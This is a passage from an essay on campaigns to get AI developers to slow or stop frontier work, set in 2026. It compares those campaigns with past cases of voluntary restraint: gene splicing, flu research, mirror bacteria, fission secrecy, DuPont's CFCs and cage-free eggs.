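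Anthropic's training delay is some evidence against Sacks's criticism, though the delay is short. Supporting the RAISE Act would also be an odd way for an established company to keep out newcomers, because the law exempts them. An agreement to limit the pace of the whole frontier is more open to suspicion, since today's leaders would stay ahead while it lasted. Officials who already distrust the companies may therefore become less willing to act when the companies ask them to, which is a drawback of the indirect route.

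### Why campaigners turned to legislators

Several groups had given up on persuading the companies well before 2026. ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, focused on briefing legislators and rallying the public. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Soares's institute decided in early 2024 to put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

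One reason to approach legislators is that a law can bind every company in a country at once, so nobody has to persuade each company and hope they trust one another. Another is that many legislators had never heard the argument. The heads of AI companies had heard it for a decade, and the Harvard event suggested that it is most persuasive the first time people hear it. Legislators also have no shares in the project and no rival laboratory to fear, though many worry about China.

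Campaigners also complained that working through the companies made advocates less honest. Some had argued in 2023 that people who wanted influence inside the industry were keeping quiet about their belief that development should stop and calling this tact. An advocate who needs nothing from a company can say publicly what the July signatories left out.

Legislators can also pressure a company directly. In 2025 dozens of British parliamentarians backed PauseAI UK's open letter to Hassabis, *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), which accused Google of breaking its safety commitments and asked it to disclose who tests its models. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to frontier development, but this letter asked only for transparency, which made it much easier for politicians to sign.

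Trazzi's group also turned to government in September 2026. On September 17, dozens of people marched past OpenAI and Anthropic to San Francisco's City Hall and urged the mayor and city legislators to declare an AI emergency, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). Trazzi explained that the companies' leaders had asked the federal government to step in but had received no answer. The protesters also called on staff to leave their jobs. Although public alarm was at its height, far fewer people came than in July, perhaps because the march was on a Thursday morning and called at short notice.

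Legislators may resemble company staff and sign statements much more readily than they vote for a ban. Public support doesn't guarantee a law. Gioino cites a survey from early 2026 in which 65% of Americans, including a majority of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. She compares this with gun control, where close to 90% of people in both parties support background checks but Congress rarely acts.

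## Cases from other fields in which insiders were asked to stop

Scientists and companies in other fields have sometimes stopped work that they or others thought dangerous or wrong. Six cases are useful for comparison with AI: gene splicing, flu viruses, mirror-image bacteria, nuclear fission, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and eggs from caged hens. Some people acted because they believed a warning and others because continuing had become expensive, so the cases give a rough idea of how much persuasion can achieve on its own.

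### Two pauses in biology

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg was joining DNA from a monkey virus to bacterial DNA when a colleague asked what would happen if the virus's tumour genes got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg held off because he couldn't be certain he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

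By the summer of 1973, scientists had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. A year later Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that the risk was potential, not demonstrated, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

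Many scientists protested against the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, but Berg (2004) says in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everyone observed it. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and decided, with some dissent, to resume the experiments under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health issued the guidelines in 1976. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Within a few years researchers had concluded that the dangers were minimal.

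The moratorium was fairly easy to keep. The people asking for it were giving up their own experiments, the wait was short, and they had already called for a conference to decide the next steps. The NIH also funded the vast majority of the work and could withdraw its support. Even so, the historian Luis Campos describes the Asilomar conference as "incredibly messy and human", and says the participants didn't start on guidelines until lawyers mentioned liability.

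Very little money was also at stake yet. Herbert Boyer, one of the signatories, didn't co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976. Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work for later disputes, such as those over stem cells and genetically modified crops, partly because economic self-interest had become stronger. His doubt applies much more strongly to AI, though he wasn't writing about it.

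Flu researchers also paused some of their work in 2012. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets. Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reports that the US government asked two journals in December 2011 to withhold the details. A month later, 39 researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments that could make the virus more transmissible in mammals, according to Asian Scientist's *Controversial H5N1 Avian Flu Research Put On Hold For 60 Days* (2012). CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reports that Fouchier and Kawaoka had promoted the pause with the chairman of the government's biosecurity advisory board.

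The researchers extended the 60-day pause to a year while governments reviewed safety conditions. The journals published both disputed papers in the meantime, so the pause stopped new experiments but not publication of the results that had caused the alarm. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka declared the moratorium over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, when only some countries had met its aims. They argued that the benefits of studying such a virus outweighed the risks because it might emerge in nature anyway.

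The U.S. government later went further than the researchers had. It suspended funding for some experiments of this kind from 2014 to 2017, and its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) now bars federal funding for work that makes pathogens more dangerous, including by making them spread more easily. Stopping privately funded work would require legislation. Some infectious-disease experts think the policy will leave the country less prepared for a pandemic, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

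The voluntary pause may have helped put the subject on governments' agendas, but the argument over the origin of Covid-19 probably did more to produce the 2026 policy. Fouchier and his colleagues had always meant to resume. In that respect their pause resembles those of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, which also came with conditions for starting again.

### The biologists who gave up mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life overwhelmingly uses only one. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and they chose mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," the biologist John Glass recalls in Ornes's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life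 will kill us all* (2026). Chinese and German government agencies also funded mirror biology.

In 2019 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study catastrophic biological risks. Esvelt came to fear that immune systems would fail to detect a mirror bacterium and that its natural predators couldn't attack it. In February 2022 he took this worry to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman raised it with leading ecologists and immunologists, and none could reassure him.

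By late 2023 a growing group was trying to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. It included Kate Adamala, who had shared the original American grant. They couldn't disprove it. Glass says he started "feeling ill" as he realised where 20 years of his own work might lead. In December 2024 Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published their warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, in *Science*, alongside a 299-page technical report. Adamala had already stopped working towards a mirror cell.

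Of the six cases, this is the closest to what advocates want from AI developers. People who had been excited about a technology decided that it might kill everyone, and gave it up though no law required them to. The method of persuasion may be worth copying. Esvelt and Relman asked specialists to find the flaw in an argument, and brought in immunologists, none of whom had attended the 2019 meeting. The scientists therefore largely convinced themselves. The process took nearly three years from Esvelt's conversation with Relman to publication, whereas most attempts to persuade AI researchers have lasted about an hour.

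But the biologists gave up very little. Mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, nobody was selling them, and researchers could keep making mirror-image molecules, which last longer in the body and could be useful as drugs.

Scientists agree much less about restraint when it would require giving up more. Adamala wants researchers to stop before making mirror ribosomes, the structures that would build a mirror cell's proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, objects that mirror ribosomes could produce medicines more efficiently and that a living mirror organism is far beyond present science. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas puts mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity.

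Institutions have still responded quickly. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders have said they won't pay for research leading to a mirror microbe, and the July 2026 US policy bars federal money for creating one. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium, but no binding global ban exists, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

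Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no group is known to be working on mirror organisms. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, say that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. They expect that some scientists may still try, because they reject the warnings or think they can control the risk. The technology needed to build one is also advancing. In 2026 researchers at Adamala's university assembled a synthetic cell from ordinary, non-mirror chemistry that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. The restraint has lasted two years so far, but no scientist has yet had to refuse to build a mirror organism that they were able to build.

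### The atomic physicists

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to get a much more competitive group of scientists to hold back. He had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, and when he heard in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, he wanted physicists to stop publishing on the subject so that Nazi Germany couldn't use their results. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard put the idea to him.

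A chain reaction is possible only if each splitting atom releases enough neutrons to split others. By mid-March, groups in New York and Paris had both found that splitting atoms release some neutrons. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to delay his paper after Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. Szilard's friends then recruited physicists in Britain and the United States, the editor of the leading American journal and a reluctant Niels Bohr. Under the plan, physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date to protect credit for the discovery but delay publication. Friendly laboratories would share the results privately.

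The plan needed Frédéric Joliot, who led the group in Paris, and he refused. He believed in open science and thought German and Soviet physicists would learn of the results anyway. He found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees with only loose ties to Columbia's physics department. He also feared that his group might lose money for its work on nuclear power if others published first. Fermi had made this fear worse by writing to Joliot about his own experiments two days after Szilard's first letter, without mentioning secrecy.

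Joliot was partly wrong about the others, since most of the physicists Szilard's friends approached had agreed to wait. A letter from Fermi or Bohr supporting the plan might have changed his answer. As in the assurance game between AI companies, one participant's doubt about the others was enough to prevent cooperation.

On April 22 *Nature* published the French estimate that each splitting atom released between three and four neutrons. Its publication prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and official research programmes followed. Szilard's failure to prevent publication clearly did some harm, although secrecy might not have delayed these programmes for long, because German chemists had discovered fission.

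Leo Szilard had much more success in 1940 at persuading physicists to keep fission research secret. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor, and this time Columbia persuaded him to keep the result secret. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly, abandoned it, and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Louis Turner of Princeton also held back a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, though he hadn't realised it did. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit used his position on a National Research Council committee to persuade journal editors to send him all papers on fission. Within weeks his committee controlled what American physicists published on the subject, with no government involvement.

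The war had changed the physicists' minds. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. Breit also had an official position, which Szilard lacked, and he needed only American laboratories to agree because the war had already stopped the British and French from publishing.

Physicists' decision to withhold fission research from publication helped keep knowledge from Germany, but it didn't slow the American bomb. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein had urged the US government to support fission research.

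Few scientists quit the bomb project once it was under way. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined because he feared a German bomb, and he left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had abandoned its attempt to build one. The project continued without any known delay, as Project Maven later did without Google. Rotblat had agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure couldn't persuade them. His departure had its main effects much later, when he helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War.

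Joseph Rotblat later recalled that many of the scientists who stayed on the Manhattan Project were curious to see whether the bomb would work, while some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan and some feared for their careers. Most of them had joined because of the threat of a German bomb, and they carried on after Germany had given up on building one. American AI companies that cite China as their reason for racing might also carry on if China stopped.

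In the spring of 1945 Szilard took his case against using the bomb to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who refused to pass his memorandum to President Truman, according to the Nuclear Museum. That July Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first heard the surrender terms and refused them. Truman probably never saw it, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6. The signatories had already finished most of the work the government needed from them, so they had little work left to withhold.

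### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont is a good example of a company giving up a dangerous product. It was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists argued that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont's officials promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the officials also argued for delaying any regulation by two or three years.

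The CFC producers' customers acted first. In 1975 the consumer-goods company Johnson Wax said it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and others followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The US government then banned most aerosol uses, but European governments mostly didn't. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market, and more of the production moved abroad. Restraint by American companies had partly helped their foreign rivals, and many people expect the same would happen in AI if one country's companies held back.

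DuPont had known of possible substitutes for CFCs since the 1970s. In 1980 it patented a way to make the leading one, according to Dialogue Earth. But the substitutes cost more, so customers wouldn't buy them while CFCs were legal. In the early 1980s new studies suggested that the damage to the ozone layer would be smaller than scientists had thought, and the Reagan administration had little interest in regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives.

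British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. The following year, DuPont's own scientists concluded that growing CFC production would cause serious ozone loss, and the head of its trade association thought strict American regulation was coming unless the industry acted decisively to prevent it. In September 1986 DuPont backed international limits on CFCs. By then CFCs were barely profitable, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few rivals could make them. DuPont also wanted assurance that the treaty wouldn't give European producers an advantage. The resulting Montreal Protocol of 1987 required cuts of about half.

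Early in March 1988, after three senators had reminded DuPont of its old promise, its chairman, Richard Heckert, was still saying that the evidence didn't justify dramatic reductions in CFCs. Then an international panel, whose only member from industry was a DuPont scientist, reported that ozone had already fallen over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. DuPont's scientists recommended ending nearly all production, and within days senior managers agreed to a complete phase-out. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that CFCs brought in $600 million a year, about 2% of the company's revenue. DuPont gave no end date because it expected to need about five years to develop substitutes for refrigeration.

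Company officials said the decision was based on science alone, and one testified that nobody had discussed its financial effects that week. That may be true, but DuPont had worked out two years earlier that it could profit from the change. Maxwell and Briscoe think the treaty needed the science, the politics and the economic incentives together. The timing supports this view. The 1974 warning led to a promise, the prospect of regulation and higher profits led to support for a treaty, and the panel's report turned that support into a phase-out.

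DuPont's promise closely resembles Dario Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. DuPont kept its promise after about 13 years, but it decided for itself which research was credible and resisted regulation for most of that time. Advocates might therefore ask Anthropic to name an independent panel, including some Anthropic scientists, to judge the evidence.

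Maxwell and Briscoe recommend finding companies that would gain from a rule and forming what they call coalitions of "the green and the greedy". Anthropic could join such a coalition for strict safety standards, since it has told investors that customers will reward trustworthy AI. But no frontier company would obviously profit from a rule against building better models.

### Cage-free eggs

Animal-welfare groups have changed companies' behaviour without needing to change what executives believe. From about 2015 they asked American restaurant chains, grocers and food manufacturers to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and ran hostile publicity campaigns against companies that refused, often targeting one company at a time. McDonald's promised in 2015 to make the change in the United States and Canada within ten years, and hundreds of other companies made similar promises. Even an executive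 who thought cages were harmless could decide that paying slightly more for eggs would cost the company less than damage to its brand.

Companies have fulfilled about nine in ten of the cage-free pledges whose deadlines had passed, according to the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups. That figure gives a small restaurant group the same weight as a supermarket chain. McDonald's finished its switch in the United States early, but some of the largest American grocers fell far behind or weakened their targets. About 40% of American laying hens were cage-free by 2024, up from roughly a tenth when the main wave of pledges began. Industry estimates suggest that meeting every pledge would have required about two-thirds.

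State laws caused part of that increase. In 2018, California voters approved a ban on selling eggs from caged hens, which applied to every seller in the state, including those that had made no promise.

The egg campaigners mostly put pressure on buyers, and customers were also the first to cut DuPont's sales of CFCs. People worried about AI have concentrated on the companies that build it, but banks, hospitals and software firms buy AI and can usually switch suppliers. Campaigners could, for example, ask these customers to buy only from developers that accept outside inspection. Getting customers to refuse better models altogether would be much harder, a problem the egg campaigners didn't face because they weren't asking anyone to stop selling eggs.

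### What the successes had in common

| Case | Who had to agree | Cost of stopping | Substitute | Could others check? | Who asked | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Laboratories worldwide, many with one funder | Some delayed experiments | Other experiments | Partly, through funders and publications | Leaders of the field | About 7 months, then guidelines |
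| Flu experiments, 2012 | A few dozen researchers | Some delayed experiments | Other flu research | Partly, through funders and regulators | The researchers and a government adviser | About a year |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | A few research groups | A distant goal | Mirror-image molecules | Only partly | Researchers, after a funder's enquiries | Two years so far |
| Fission results, 1939–40 | Laboratories in several countries, then mainly American ones | Credit and perhaps funding | Private circulation | Yes, because publication is public | Refugee physicists, then an official committee | Weeks in 1939, then through the war |
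| CFCs, 1988 | Fewer than six major producers | A barely profitable product | Yes, at a higher price | Yes, through production data | Scientists, campaigners and regulators | Permanently |
| Caged eggs, from 2015 | Hundreds of buyers, one at a time | Dearer eggs | Cage-free eggs | Partly, through company reports | Campaigners | Still in progress |

In every successful case, the people asked to stop could do so without giving up their main work or business. Biologists did other experiments, DuPont sold other chemicals, and McDonald's kept selling breakfast. A short pause would meet this condition for frontier AI companies, but a permanent stop would not, because building more capable models is their main purpose.

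Most of the successes also had an institution that could constrain people who weren't persuaded. The NIH could withhold grants, Breit's committee could hold back papers, and the Montreal Protocol bound DuPont's competitors. AI has no equivalent yet, since no single funder supports most of the research and the White House accord is voluntary. DuPont's managers expected regulation if they did nothing, whereas an AI executive in late 2026 has much less reason to expect a law against building superintelligence.

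AI compares more favorably on the number of participants and on who is asking. Fewer than ten companies are near the frontier, about as many as there were major CFC makers, though some of the AI companies are in China. Many of the people calling for a slower pace are, like Berg and Adamala, senior researchers whose own work would be affected. Checking compliance is possible in principle, but nobody has built a system for it.

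Knowing when a pause will end seems to help people agree to one. Berg's group asked for a conference early the next year, and the flu researchers began with 60 days. Adamala and her colleagues set no end date, but they were giving up something that didn't yet exist.

Six cases can't establish any of this firmly, especially because people remember them partly for how they turned out. Five of the six involved substantial restraint, and the sixth failed in 1939 and succeeded a year later. Ignored warnings often leave no record. If historians record every success but only one failure in ten, five known successes and one known failure would represent five successes in 15 attempts. Successes could also be missing from the record, because nobody writes the history of a dangerous project that was quietly never begun.

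The best reason to think AI will be harder to stop is that it could give those who control it power over rivals. Nobody expected that from CFCs or gene splicing. Only fission offered anything similar, and the physicists working on it kept secrets from Germany while helping their own government build the bomb as fast as it could.

The best reason to think AI developers could be easier to persuade is that they would die too if the worst warnings are right. DuPont's managers faced a slightly higher risk of skin cancer, and most of the people buying eggs faced no danger. Only the mirror-life researchers believed that their own project could kill everyone, themselves included, and they gave it up without being required or paid to, and with no end date. But they were at least a decade from succeeding, and a technology that already worked and earned billions of dollars would be much harder to give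 up.
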